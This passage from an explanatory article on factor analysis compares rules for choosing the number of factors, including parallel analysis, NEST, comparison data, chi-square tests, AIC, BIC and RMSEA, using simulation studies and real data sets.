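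Ruengvirayudh and Brooks (2022), in *Sample Size for Parallel Analysis and Not-So-Common Criteria for Dimensions*, compared the two matrices on real exam results. They drew repeated samples from about 400,000 Thai students' answers to nine mathematics questions, which were chosen because they appeared to measure one factor. In samples of 1,000 students, the full matrix gave an average of 1.00 factors whether the threshold was the mean or the 95th percentile. The reduced matrix gave 2.06 with the mean and 1.55 with the 95th percentile. The 95th-percentile average was up from 1.48 in samples of 500, as one would expect if weak influences were beginning to pass the threshold. Because these are real answers, however, nobody knows that the true number of factors is one.

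### Simulation or permutation

The analyst can also shuffle the real data instead of generating random numbers. In Buja and Eyuboglu's 1992 version, each column is shuffled separately, so that one person's answer to the first question ends up beside another person's answer to the second. Each variable keeps its own distribution, but any remaining correlation is due to chance. Dobriban and Owen describe a default of 19 shuffles, where the analyst keeps a factor only if its observed eigenvalue is larger than the matching eigenvalue from every shuffle. If there are no factors, the first real eigenvalue has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so this is another way to set a 5% error rate.

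Braeken and van Assen report that parallel analysis is robust to the distributions of the variables, so the choice between simulating normal data and permuting the observed data usually matters little. It can matter when a few extreme scores dominate some variables. Shuffling may put extreme scores from two variables in the same row and produce a large chance correlation, which would rarely occur in simulated normal data. A factor near the threshold could then be kept under simulation but rejected under permutation.

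Permutation also made it easier to prove results about parallel analysis, which had been used for half a century with little theory behind it. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) treats the data as the sum of a signal from the factors and noise. Shuffling leaves the distribution of the noise unchanged but spreads the signal, which had been concentrated in a few directions, weakly over many. The largest eigenvalue after shuffling is therefore close to the largest that noise alone would produce. Dobriban proved that, as the numbers of people and variables grow together, parallel analysis keeps every factor clearly above this noise level and drops every factor clearly below it.

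The proof requires many variables, factors that each affect more than a few of them, and factors that are not too strong. With few variables, too much of the signal survives the shuffling, and the analyst overestimates the noise. Even where the theorem holds, the method detects only the factors that stand out from the noise at a given sample size, which can be fewer than the number in the population. A weak factor may be undetectable with 100 people and obvious with 1,000.

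### Why "no factors" is the wrong comparison

Parallel analysis correctly compares the first eigenvalue with the first eigenvalue from data without factors. If the observed one is larger, the analyst concludes that there is at least one factor, but the procedure still compares the second eigenvalue with one from data that have no factors.

A large first eigenvalue leaves less variance for the others, which is why the empirical Kaiser criterion lowers its later thresholds. Suppose that two factors correlate at 0.7, and each has four variables with loadings of 0.8. Using formulas that Braeken and van Assen give for this kind of model, the population eigenvalues are

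e₁ = 1 + 3 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.7 × 0.64 = 4.71

e₂ = 1 + 3 × 0.64 − 4 × 0.7 × 0.64 = 1.13

and the other six are 0.36 each. The second is three times as large as the third, and even the rule of one would count it. But in random data with eight variables and 100 people, the second eigenvalue averages about 1.3, so parallel analysis will usually keep one factor.

The random data divide a total variance of 8 fairly evenly among eight components. In the real data, the first component accounts for 4.71, which leaves 3.29 for the other seven, an average of 0.47 each. If there were only one factor, chance would raise the largest of these seven to about 0.7, and an eigenvalue of 1.13 is far above that.

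When factors correlate and each has few variables, the typical error of parallel analysis is under-extraction, which means keeping fewer factors than the model that produced the data. The first component then absorbs what the factors share, and the later ones contain only what distinguishes them. Achim stresses that the second component in such a case is not a minor factor. An analyst who ignores it will treat two important influences as one.

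A larger sample lowers the second threshold in this example, but never below 1. With 1,000 people, it falls to about 1.09, and the second factor usually passes. Parallel analysis on the full matrix would therefore miss a second factor with an eigenvalue of 0.9 even with unlimited data.

Dobriban calls the effect of a strong factor on weaker ones "shadowing". Dobriban and Owen expect it wherever one influence dominates, such as the general movement of the stock market or overall ability in school tests. Analysts usually know about these dominant factors in advance and are more interested in the smaller ones. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) simulated data with two factors and tested both shuffling and a variant that randomly reverses the signs of the entries. Each method found both factors when they were strong, but only one when the other was weak.

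Dobriban and Owen's remedy is deflation, which estimates the first factor's contribution, subtracts it from the data, and searches what remains for more factors. Each subtraction lowers the next threshold, which may let in another factor, and subtracting that one lowers the threshold again. They thought deflation kept too many factors on human genetic data, as ordinary parallel analysis did. They then adopted a stricter rule, which keeps a factor only if it is strong enough that subtracting its estimate improves accuracy. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) reports that shadowing still affects the deflated and sign-reversing versions of parallel analysis.

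Correcting for the size of the first factor can greatly change the number of factors kept. In the cultural competence data, the first component accounts for 24.5 of the 84 units of variance, leaving an average of 0.72 for each of the others. The empirical Kaiser criterion, which makes this correction, would keep at least ten factors, while parallel analysis would keep four or six. Some of the extra factors may only reflect groups of similarly worded questions, and the eigenvalues alone aren't enough to identify which ones.

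### Adding the earlier factors to the simulated data

Green, Xu and Thompson, in *Relative Accuracy of Two Modified Parallel Analysis Methods*, give a general fix for parallel analysis, which is to test the k-th factor against simulated data that contain k − 1 factors. Three methods do this in different ways.

| Method | Factors in the simulated data when testing factor k | What the analyst compares |
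|---|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | None | The k-th eigenvalue |
| Revised parallel analysis | k − 1 | The k-th eigenvalue, usually of the reduced matrix |
| Comparison data | k − 1 in one set, k in another | The whole list of eigenvalues |
| Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test | k − 1 | The k-th eigenvalue of the full matrix |

Green, Levy and others introduced revised parallel analysis in 2012. Its first step is the same as in ordinary parallel analysis. If the first factor passes, the analyst fits a one-factor model to the real data, generates many data sets from the estimated loadings, and uses the 95th percentile of their second eigenvalues as the threshold. If the real second eigenvalue is larger, the analyst fits a two-factor model and tests the third eigenvalue in the same way, and so on until an eigenvalue fails. In the example of two factors correlated at 0.7, the second threshold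 would be about 0.7 instead of 1.3, and the second factor would easily pass.

The repair works only if the fitted model imitates the data well. Green and his co-authors tried building the model from principal components and from common factors. Achim rejects components because they mix some unique variance into the supposed factors, so data generated from the first k components must have larger leading eigenvalues than the real data. But *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* uses components because the common-factor version performed very badly in simulations it cites. Achim's simulations favour common factors, so the disagreement may come partly from the kinds of data each study generated.

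### The comparison data method

Ruscio and Roche, also in 2012, proposed asking whether one more factor makes the simulated data resemble the real data more closely. The computer first builds a large artificial population with one factor, choosing loadings that reproduce the real correlations as well as one factor can. Goretzko and Ruscio (2023), in *The comparison data forest*, explain that the population also copies the distribution of each variable, so a question that nearly everyone answers the same way remains lopsided. The computer then draws several hundred samples, each as large as the real one, and calculates how far each sample's eigenvalues are from the real ones:

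RMSR = √( (1/p) × Σ (eⱼ − eⱼ*)² )

Here eⱼ is the j-th eigenvalue of the real data, eⱼ* is the j-th eigenvalue of the simulated sample, and the sum is over all p eigenvalues. RMSR stands for root mean squared residual.

The computer does the same with a two-factor population. If the RMSR values tend to be lower with two factors, the analyst accepts the second factor and tries a third. To decide whether the improvement is large enough, the analyst uses the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two groups of numbers by their ranks. Ruscio and Roche used a significance level of 0.30 instead of the usual 0.05 because they found it gave a good balance between too many factors and too few.

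This question differs from the one in revised parallel analysis, because a further factor may be real and still improve the match to the eigenvalues too little to count. Achim considers this a disadvantage if the aim is to find every factor, since the method implicitly trades accuracy against simplicity. That trade-off also depends on the number of simulated samples, which is unrelated to the people studied. The Mann–Whitney test becomes more sensitive as this number grows, so a small improvement could fail with 250 samples and pass with 2,000.

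Goretzko and Ruscio found that the method tends to keep too few factors. They also built a variant, the comparison data forest, which tends to keep too many. It uses the simulated samples to train a machine-learning model to predict the number of factors from the eigenvalues and other properties of a correlation matrix. The analyst then applies the model to the real data.

### The Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test

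Achim's Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test, or NEST, keeps the logic of revised parallel analysis and changes two details. To test whether k factors are sufficient, the analyst does the following:

1. Fit a model with k factors, starting from k = 0. Re-estimate the communalities from the loadings until they stop changing.
2. Generate 500 data sets from the model. Each simulated person receives k random factor scores and p random unique scores, and the loadings combine them into p variables.
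3. Compute the eigenvalues of each full correlation matrix and take the one in position k + 1.
4. If no more than 25 of the 500 are as large as the real one, reject the model and repeat with k + 1 factors. Otherwise, stop and keep k.

Revised parallel analysis uses the squared multiple correlations as communalities without improving them, and tests the eigenvalues of the reduced matrix. In Achim's simulations, it rejected the correct number of factors more often than the intended 5%, and NEST did so less often.

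NEST uses the full matrix but has no minimum threshold of 1, which helps it detect the second factor with an eigenvalue of 0.9. A one-factor model for those six variables implies a second eigenvalue of 0.78. With 3,000 people, sampling error raises the 95th percentile of that eigenvalue to only about 0.85, so NEST will usually find the second factor.

The same sensitivity means that NEST does not ignore minor factors. Its null hypothesis is that k factors explain the correlations completely, so even a small remaining influence makes the hypothesis false, and a large enough sample will usually reveal that influence. Achim intends this. He says that the number of factors to report depends on the purpose of the study, and that an analyst may well discard minor factors to get a simpler picture but should know about them first.

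These rules give a meaningful number of factors only if the factor model is a reasonable description of the data. Caron (2025), in *A Comparison of the Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test to Other Stopping Rules*, points out that infinitely many correlation matrices have the same eigenvalues. The 24 Holzinger–Swineford tests, for example, have 276 correlations but only 24 eigenvalues. Most matrices with a given list of eigenvalues have no meaningful factor structure, yet all these rules would still return a number of factors for them. Caron advises designing the questionnaire carefully, since no stopping rule can make up for variables that don't measure anything in common.

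## Likelihood tests, information criteria and the idea of a true number

Instead of comparing eigenvalues, an analyst can fit the factor model with one factor, then two, then three, and compare how well each version reproduces the correlations. The fit improves with every extra factor, so the analyst must still decide when the improvement is too small to justify another one.

Statisticians usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the loadings and unique variances that make the likelihood L as large as possible. L is the probability density that the model gives to the observed data, typically assuming that the variables have a normal distribution. Statisticians usually work with −2 ln L, which gets lower as the fit improves.

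With p variables and m factors, the number of free parameters is

q = pm + p − m(m − 1)/2

The model has pm loadings and p unique variances. The last term subtracts the loadings that an analyst could set to zero just by rotating the factors. For 24 variables, q is 93 with three factors and 114 with four, so a fourth factor adds 21 parameters.

### The chi-square test

The traditional test compares the m-factor model with an unrestricted model, which reproduces the sample correlations exactly. If m factors are enough and the sample is large, the difference in −2 ln L between the two models follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of variances and correlations minus q. For 24 variables and four factors, this is 300 − 114 = 186. If four factors are enough, the difference should average 186 and exceed about 219 in only 5% of samples. The analyst starts with one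 factor and adds more until the test no longer rejects the model.

For the 24 Holzinger–Swineford tests, the difference with four factors is 246.36, so the test rejects four factors. The statistician Karl Jöreskog still judged the fit reasonable and kept them. Akaike (1987), in *Factor Analysis and AIC*, agreed with Jöreskog and concluded that the usual significance levels don't suit the choice of how many factors to keep.

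The test can also keep too few factors if the sample is small. Asparouhov and Muthén (2024), in *Testing the number of factors in EFA and CFA*, simulated 100 samples of 500 people, with ten variables and three factors, two of which correlated at 0.7. The test gave three factors in 96 samples and two in the other four. It failed to reject two factors in 38% of samples with 200 people, and in none with 1,000.

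Another version of the test compares m factors with m + 1. For a fourth factor among 24 variables, the analyst checks whether −2 ln L falls by more than 32.7, the 5% chi-square cutoff for 21 degrees of freedom. However, the chi-square distribution isn't quite right for this comparison, because the standard theory assumes that the true value of a parameter lies inside its possible range. A two-factor model becomes a one-factor model when its factors correlate at exactly 1, which is the edge of the range. Asparouhov and Muthén cite simulations by Hayashi, Bentler and Yuan in which this test added a false factor about 15% of the time instead of 5%.

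Their own simulation had a lower rate, 4%, but mainly because the four-factor model often could not be included in the comparison. In 65% of samples, the computer either failed to fit it or produced impossible values, such as a negative unique variance. A result with impossible values, called an improper solution, often means that the model has more factors than the data can support.

### AIC and BIC

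Hirotugu Akaike proposed choosing the model that should best predict new data from the same population. Maximum likelihood fits the parameters partly to accidents of the sample. On average, the fitted values make −2 ln L about q lower in that sample than the true values would. On new data, the fitted values do about q worse than the true ones. The sample therefore makes the model look better than it is by about 2q, and Akaike's information criterion (AIC) adds this amount back:

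AIC = −2 ln L + 2q

The analyst keeps the number of factors with the lowest AIC. For the 24 tests, the four-factor model's AIC is 125.64 lower than the unrestricted model's, which agrees with Jöreskog's judgement. The simpler version that Jöreskog preferred has 45 fewer parameters and an even lower AIC. But Akaike did not compare four factors with three or five here, so the example supports using AIC more than it supports choosing four factors.

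Gideon Schwarz introduced the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) in 1978:

BIC = −2 ln L + q ln N

Here N is the number of people. BIC approximates how probable each model is after seeing the data, if all the candidates were equally probable beforehand. Dziak, Coffman and colleagues explain in *Sensitivity and Specificity of Information Criteria* that half the difference between two models' BICs approximates the logarithm of the odds between them. If one model's BIC is lower by 10, the odds in its favour are about 150 to 1.

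The two criteria differ only in the penalty for each parameter, which is 2 for AIC and ln N for BIC. BIC's penalty is larger in any sample of eight or more people. With 24 variables, a fourth factor adds 21 parameters, so −2 ln L must fall by more than 2 × 21 = 42 to lower AIC. With 500 people, it must fall by more than 21 × ln 500, or about 131, to lower BIC. If the fourth factor lowers −2 ln L by 80, AIC falls by 38 and BIC rises by 51, so only an analyst using AIC would add the factor.

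When one model is a special case of another, choosing between them by AIC or BIC is equivalent to a likelihood test with an unusual significance level. For one extra parameter, Dziak and colleagues put this level at about 16% for AIC, and for BIC at 3.2% with 100 people and 0.9% with 1,000. They don't regard either criterion as a defective version of the other, because AIC gives more protection against leaving out something real and BIC gives more against adding something false.

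When a false factor adds 21 parameters, ordinary chi-square theory implies that AIC would include it only about 0.4% of the time. Dziak and colleagues fitted three and four factors to the 24 tests, treated each solution as a true population, and drew 1,000 samples at each sample size, from 50 to 600 people. But AIC kept too many factors in around 15% of samples, whatever their size. This is probably because a false factor can capture whichever chance correlations are strongest, so it improves the fit by more than chi-square theory predicts.

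BIC almost never kept too many factors in these simulations, but it often kept too few in small samples. With more than 300 or 400 people, none of the criteria kept too few very often. A criterion with a penalty of 3 for each parameter performed well overall, although it has little theory behind it.

### Why larger samples give more factors

A real factor improves the fit by a roughly constant amount for each person, so its total contribution grows in proportion to N. The average AIC values that Asparouhov and Muthén report make it possible to calculate this contribution for the third factor in their simulation, which adds eight parameters:

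| People | Average fall in −2 ln L from the third factor | Fall needed to lower AIC | Fall needed to lower BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 27 | 16 | 42 |
| 500 | 50 | 16 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 16 | 55 |

The third factor is real, and its average contribution exceeds AIC's threshold at every sample size. With 200 people, it falls below BIC's threshold. With 500, it almost equals the threshold, and BIC gave two factors in 52 samples and three in 48. With 1,000, BIC gave three factors in 99% of samples.

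Asparouhov and Muthén argue that BIC's penalty is unfair in exploratory analysis. Each new factor adds a loading for nearly every variable, and most of these may be close to zero, so they increase the penalty without improving the fit. When they fixed those loadings at zero in advance, the third factor added only three parameters, and BIC gave three factors in all 100 samples of 500 people.

The same arithmetic applies to minor factors. Suppose that 24 variables share a weak fourth influence, and that adding a factor for it lowers −2 ln L by an average of 0.05 per person, on top of the 21 that standard theory expects from chance. The average fall reaches the chi-square cutoff of 32.7 at about 230 people and AIC's threshold of 42 at about 420. BIC's threshold grows with the logarithm of the sample size, so the fall doesn't reach it until about 2,900 people. A weaker influence would need a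 larger sample, but with enough people, any real influence that the model can represent passes all three thresholds.

A large sample alone does not make AIC add factors. In the simulations based on the 24 tests, the populations had exactly three or four factors, and AIC's error rate stayed near 15%. If the number of factors AIC chooses keeps rising as the sample grows, the correlations probably contain something that the smaller models don't explain, perhaps a minor factor or two questions with similar wording.

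Statisticians often recommend BIC because it is consistent, meaning that its chance of choosing the smallest correct model approaches 100% as the sample grows. This holds only if one of the candidate models is correct. If the data contain more minor factors than any candidate model includes, BIC will also keep adding factors as the sample grows.

### Measuring misfit instead of testing it

Some analysts accept that the model is only approximate and measure how far it is from the population. A common measure is the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which divides the excess misfit by the sample size and the degrees of freedom:

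RMSEA = √( (χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1)) )

Here χ² is the statistic from the test against the unrestricted model, and RMSEA is zero if χ² is below df. The analyst keeps the smallest number of factors for which RMSEA is below a cutoff, usually 0.05 or 0.06.

For the 145 children who took the 24 tests, the four-factor model has an RMSEA of 0.047, which passes the 0.05 cutoff, although the chi-square test rejects the model. With ten times as many children and the same misfit in the population, χ² would average about 790 instead of 246 and the test would reject the model overwhelmingly, but RMSEA would still be about 0.047.

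This stability can also mean choosing too few factors. In the simulation by Asparouhov and Muthén, RMSEA with a cutoff of 0.06 gave two factors instead of three in 59 of the 100 samples of 500 people, and they note that larger samples would not help. Two factors can reproduce the correlations produced by three quite closely when two of the three correlate at 0.7.

### Minor factors and the true number

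Nobody knows how many minor factors there are in real data, so Tucker, Koopman and Linn created artificial data with a known number. In *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices*, they constructed correlations among 20 variables from three or seven major factors and 180 minor ones. The minor factors had random loadings, and each was typically 2% weaker than the one before. They stopped at 180 because any further loadings would have been trivial. The matrices represented whole populations, so the results were free of sampling error.

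When the major factors accounted for 60% to 80% of each variable's variance, their number was still easy to find. With three major factors, the eigenvalues dropped clearly after the third, whether or not there were minor factors. Guttman's best lower bound, which covers both major and minor factors, was 3 without minor factors and 12 when minor factors supplied all the remaining variance.

When the major factors accounted for only 20% to 40% of the variance, even extracting the right number of factors did not recover them all. Tucker, Koopman and Linn extracted seven factors from matrices with seven major factors, then rotated the extracted and major factors to match as closely as possible. They scored each match from 0, for unrelated loadings, to 1, for the same pattern. The worst match scored 0.94 without minor factors, but 0.004 when minor factors supplied the rest of the variance, so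 one of the seven extracted dimensions had almost nothing to do with the major factors. Extracting 12 factors raised the worst score only to 0.56.

Whether a factor is major or minor also depends on the researcher. Tucker, Koopman and Linn defined the major factors as the influences that the experimenter wishes to study. If a questionnaire is meant to measure anxiety, reading ability may be a minor factor, but it would be a major one for a researcher who used the same answers to study reading.

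Lloyd Humphreys argued in 1964 that the full number of factors is probably infinite. Cattell, who also thought it very large, told analysts to look for the number worth keeping. Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013) add in *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* that the factor model is never exactly true, because answers rarely depend linearly on factors and loadings differ from person to person. Even if a finite true number exists, psychologists may never have enough data to find it, and they may not need it if they only want to describe or predict.

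Preacher and colleagues still think it is worthwhile to search for an approximately correct number of factors. They look for an m such that m factors fit reasonably well, m − 1 fit substantially worse, and m + 1 do not fit substantially better. This describes the artificial data with three strong major factors well. But if the influences on the data weaken gradually, each extra factor will improve the fit only slightly less than the last, and there may be no m that meets all three conditions. Analysts could also disagree about how large a "substantial" difference is.

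### Closest to the truth or most replicable

Preacher and colleagues distinguish the goal of finding the model closest to the process that produced the data from the goal of finding the model that best predicts the correlations in a new sample from the same population. Analysts often treat these goals as one. The distinction is based on work by Robert Cudeck and Susan Henly, who divided a model's error into two parts. Approximation error is the misfit that would remain if the analyst fitted the model to the whole population. Estimation error comes from estimating the parameters from a sample.

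Adding a factor reduces approximation error but increases estimation error, because there are more parameters to estimate from the same data. In the example with 24 variables and a weak fourth influence, a fourth factor removes 0.05 of approximation error per person. With 200 people, its 21 parameters add about 21/200, or 0.105, of estimation error, so predictions get worse. With 1,000 people, they add only 0.021, and predictions improve. The most replicable number of factors therefore rises with the sample size, even when the population stays the same.

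Preacher and colleagues' first simulation tested which criterion best finds the number of major factors. It used 9, 12 or 15 variables, with at least one major factor and at most one for every three variables, which gives 12 combinations. The major factors accounted for 60% of the variance. They added minor factors by Tucker, Koopman and Linn's method and scaled them so that a model with the correct number of major factors had a population RMSEA of exactly 0.05. For each combination, they generated 1,000 populations and drew samples of 100, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 people. They compared AIC, BIC and two rules that keep the smallest number of factors with an RMSEA below 0.05. One rule uses RMSEA itself, and the other uses the lower end of its 90% confidence interval.

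The rule based on the lower end of RMSEA's confidence interval rarely kept too many factors and worked well at every sample size. The rule based on RMSEA's point estimate kept too many with 100 people. AIC did well with 100 people but kept far too many in larger samples, especially when there were few major factors. BIC did well overall but also kept extra factors with 3,000 people, as expected when minor factors are real.

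The simulation's design favoured the winning rule, because the rule's cutoff of 0.05 matched the misfit that Preacher and colleagues had built into the populations. Once the model has all the major factors, the lower end of the interval should therefore fall below the cutoff about 95% of the time. If the minor factors had been strong enough to produce an RMSEA of 0.08, the same rule would have kept some of them in large samples. The simulation shows that the rule works when the analyst knows roughly how much misfit to tolerate.

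In the second simulation, Preacher and colleagues drew two samples from each population. They fitted the models to one sample, then calculated the likelihood of the other with the estimated parameters held fixed. With 100 people, the number of factors that predicted best was usually the number of major factors. With more people, it was higher, sometimes much higher. Overall, AIC came closest to the number that predicted best. BIC chose too few factors, and the two RMSEA rules did even worse as the samples and the number of variables grew.

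They also analysed a real questionnaire on personal values, which Colorado high school students had completed in 1969. Its 30 questions were meant to measure three things: the value placed on academic achievement, social love and independence. Preacher and colleagues fitted the models to 212 students and used another 213 to test the predictions:

| Factors | BIC | AIC | RMSEA | Lower end of RMSEA interval | Log-likelihood of the other students |
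|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17,244.8 | 16,852.1 | 0.059 | 0.051 | −8,219.4 |
| 4 | 17,293.4 | 16,810.0 | 0.052 | 0.044 | −8,208.5 |
| 5 | 17,357.5 | 16,786.9 | 0.047 | 0.037 | −8,209.3 |
| 6 | 17,427.3 | 16,772.8 | 0.041 | 0.030 | −8,202.8 |
| 7 | 17,508.3 | 16,773.2 | 0.038 | 0.025 | −8,198.5 |
| 8 | 17,578.5 | 16,766.2 | 0.031 | 0.013 | −8,210.2 |

BIC gives three factors, RMSEA gives five and AIC gives eight. The lower end of the interval is 0.051 with three factors, so the rule strictly gives four, although Preacher and colleagues count this result as support for three. The seven-factor model had the highest log-likelihood on the other students' answers, so it predicted them best.

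Much of the disagreement comes from the penalties. The fourth factor adds 27 parameters and lowers −2 ln L by 96, which is well above the AIC penalty of 54 for those parameters and well below the BIC penalty of 145.

AIC chose eight factors, within one of the number that predicted best, but its model predicted slightly worse than the four-factor model. The two groups of students came from a single random split, and another split might have favoured a different number. "Replicable" here means only that a model predicts the correlations in new data well, which it can do even if a fresh analysis of those data would produce different factors. Preacher and colleagues report that the loadings become hard to interpret after a certain point.

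They recommend the lower end of the RMSEA confidence interval for finding the approximately correct number of factors and AIC for prediction. If the two criteria select different numbers, they prefer the more replicable model, provided it fits acceptably and its factors make sense.

### Three senses of "arbitrary"

Someone who calls the number of factors arbitrary may only mean that it is hard to estimate. Asparouhov and Muthén simulated data with three factors, so an answer of two is wrong. BIC gave that answer in about half of the samples of 500 people and almost never in samples of 1,000. When there is a true number, as here, collecting more data is a good way to find it.

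A stronger claim is that no fixed number exists. If a few strong influences are followed by gradually weaker ones without end, larger samples will reveal more factors, with no natural stopping point. A cutoff such as an RMSEA of 0.05 will still produce a number, but a different cutoff would produce another. Two analysts can agree on how much each factor adds to the fit, as estimated from the data, and still disagree about how many factors there are.

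The right number may also depend on the purpose. A researcher who wants a short summary of what the Colorado students valued can defend three factors, while one who wants to predict the correlations in another group of about 200 students can defend seven. But once the purpose and the sample size are fixed, some numbers are better than others, and the analyst can test them on new data.

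## How accurate the rules are, and what too few or too many factors do

Researchers compare the rules on samples drawn from models with a known number of factors. A rule's hit rate is the share of samples in which it finds that number.

### Hit rates in simulated data

In an influential 1986 study, William Zwick and Wayne Velicer compared rules for choosing the number of factors. They constructed 48 population correlation matrices, varying the number of variables, the number of factors and the size of the loadings, and drew ten samples from each (Pearson, Mundfrom and Piccone, 2013, *A Comparison of Ten Methods for Determining the Number of Factors*). Parallel analysis did best. Velicer's minimum average partial (MAP) rule was accurate when each factor had many variables. MAP removes principal components from the data one at a time and chooses the number at which the average squared correlation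 between what remains of the variables is lowest. The scree test, which Zwick and Velicer had found in 1982 to work well, was more accurate than the eigenvalue-greater-than-one rule.

Zwick and Velicer mainly studied rules based on principal components, so Pearson and colleagues added rules based on common factors and ran two larger simulations, with samples of 200 or 500 people. The first had 216,000 samples, one to six uncorrelated factors, and 4 to 12 variables per factor. Many variables loaded on several factors. The second had 100,000 samples and two to six factors. Each variable loaded on only one factor, and in half the conditions the factors correlated at 0.4.

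The last two columns of the table come from a difficult case in the second simulation, with six factors correlated at 0.4, many loadings around 0.5 or lower, and 200 people per sample.

| Rule | Hit rate, first simulation | Hit rate, second simulation | Average answer, 24 variables (correct: 6) | Average answer, 72 variables (correct: 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue greater than one | 79% | 44% | 7.7 | 21.2 |
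| Parallel analysis, full matrix | 81% | 96% | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Parallel analysis, reduced matrix | 94% | 99% | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| MAP | 91% | 79% | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Chi-square test | 93% | 91% | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| AIC | 85% | 87% | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| BIC | 93% | 85% | 1.4 | 3.8 |

With four variables per factor, most rules keep too few factors, and BIC and MAP average little more than one. With twelve variables per factor, most rules average almost exactly six. BIC still keeps too few because its penalty grows with the number of variables. A sixth factor adds 67 parameters, so −2 ln L must fall by about 355 for BIC to keep it. The eigenvalue-greater-than-one rule does much worse with twelve variables per factor than with four.

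An automated scree test, the standard error scree, had the lowest hit rates, 64% and 37%. In its worst condition, it kept 30 too many factors on average.

A rule's hit rate depends on the conditions simulated. The eigenvalue-greater-than-one rule fell from 79% to 44% between the two simulations, while parallel analysis on the full matrix rose from 81% to 96%. Pearson and colleagues warn that these overall rates apply only to the conditions they examined. In the first simulation, nearly all the rules were right almost every time when there were no more than three factors and they explained at least 60% of every variable's variance. *Impact of different conditions on accuracy of five rules*, which reports 138,000 simulations, also found that every rule worked in favourable conditions and that the eigenvalue-greater-than-one rule was the worst overall. Eaton (1991) found in *Determining the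 Number of Principal Components* that accuracy depended most on the size of the loadings and the number of variables for each component. Sample size had a less consistent effect.

Caron tested some newer rules on 24 variables with one, two, three, four, six or eight factors. The loadings ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, the correlations between factors from 0 to 0.3, and the samples from 120 to 480 people. He simulated each of the 360 resulting scenarios 1,000 times. With one or two factors, parallel analysis, NEST and the empirical Kaiser criterion were right about 99% of the time. The chi-square test and the Hull method, which looks for an elbow in a measure of fit instead of in the eigenvalues, were right only about 80% of the time. The chi-square test did better in Pearson and colleagues' simulations, perhaps because they used a small-sample correction.

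With six or eight factors, all five rules tended to keep too few. NEST and parallel analysis came closest, and NEST was less affected by correlations between factors. But parallel analysis did better than NEST when there were eight factors and all the loadings were 0.4. Caron used the mean of the random eigenvalues as the threshold for parallel analysis, while NEST uses the stricter 95th percentile. The chi-square test almost matched NEST in the hard cases because its tendency to keep too many factors partly offset the general tendency to keep too few.

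Missing answers can also change the ranking. Goretzko (2021), in *Factor Retention in Exploratory Factor Analysis With Missing Data*, deleted 10% or 25% of the values from simulated data and filled the gaps in several ways. The comparison data method found the right number of factors 96% of the time with one way of filling the gaps, but less than 70% of the time with the others. Parallel analysis on the reduced matrix stayed above 90% throughout, while the full-matrix version tended to keep too few factors. Goretzko also cites a 2019 comparison by Max Auerswald and Morten Moshagen, which found no rule that was best under all conditions. *Estimating the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* reports that a later method, which chooses the number of factors that best predicts new data, does slightly better than parallel analysis, AIC and BIC.

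The direction of each rule's errors is more consistent than its hit rate:

| Rule | Usual error | Conditions that cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue greater than one | Too many | Many variables, weak loadings, small samples |
| Scree plot read by eye | Either | No clear bend, or several |
| Parallel analysis, full matrix | Too few | Correlated factors with few variables each |
| Parallel analysis, reduced matrix | Slightly too few; too many if there are minor factors | Few variables for each factor; large samples |
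| MAP | Too few | Few variables for each factor, weak loadings, correlated factors |
| Chi-square test | Too many | Minor factors in large samples |
| AIC | One too many; more if there are minor factors | Most conditions; large samples |
| BIC | Too few | Weak loadings, small samples, correlated factors |
| Empirical Kaiser criterion | Too few | Factors with eigenvalues near or below 1 |
| NEST | Too few | Many factors with weak loadings, small samples |
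| Hull method | Too few | Most conditions with two or more factors |

All these hit rates come from simulations in which the researchers set the true number of factors. Caron also gave every variable in a scenario the same loading and used only normally distributed data. In Pearson and colleagues' simulations, the chi-square test rejected the correct number only about 5% of the time in most conditions, as it should when the model is exactly right. Yet it rejects four factors for the 24 Holzinger–Swineford tests, which suggests real data are messier than these simulations.

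Parallel analysis on the reduced matrix was at least as accurate as the full-matrix version in all 216 conditions of the first simulation, but Pearson and colleagues describe no minor factors in their populations. With minor factors and large samples, the reduced-matrix version would lose some of its advantage.

### A disagreement over software code

The rules can disagree much more on real data. In *Teaching Software Metrology*, Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues (2024) analysed 21 measurements of about 1,000 classes (units of code) from the program Apache Maven. They chose the measurements to reflect six properties, including the size of a class, how well its parts belong together, and how much other classes use it.

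| Method | Number of factors |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | 21 |
| Eigenvalue greater than one | 5 |
| Scree plot | 2, 4 or 7 |
| Theory | 6 |

Parallel analysis kept 21 factors, as many as there were measurements, which cannot be useful. With 21 variables, a model with more than 15 factors has more parameters than there are variances and correlations to fit. Ralph and colleagues blame the large data set, but their counting method also contributed. They used the reduced matrix, whose later eigenvalues can be negative, and counted every observed eigenvalue above the corresponding random average. The last observed eigenvalue was −0.18 and its random average was −0.20, so they counted it as a factor, although no factor can account for a negative amount of variance. Even without the eight negative eigenvalues, 13 factors would remain.

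The answer of five is doubtful for a similar reason. Some eigenvalues in that calculation are also negative, which is impossible for a full correlation matrix, so Ralph and colleagues must have applied the rule to a reduced one. Preacher and MacCallum call this a common misuse. In the parallel analysis, the sixth eigenvalue of the reduced matrix is 1.02. Restoring the 1s on the diagonal cannot lower an eigenvalue, so the standard rule would keep at least six factors.

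Ralph and colleagues tentatively kept seven factors. One had only two measurements with sizeable loadings, one meant to reflect size and the other cohesion. They wanted at least three measurements for each factor, so they reduced the number of factors to six. The two measurements then loaded on a factor for how much other classes use a class, although in theory neither belonged there. Ralph and colleagues removed both, along with a third that loaded mainly on the wrong factor. The final solution has six factors with three measurements each, exactly as their theory predicted. But they had also relied on theory when deciding which measurements to remove, so the match is weak evidence for it. They recommend testing such a model on a larger and different set of code.

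### Why one more factor can change the others

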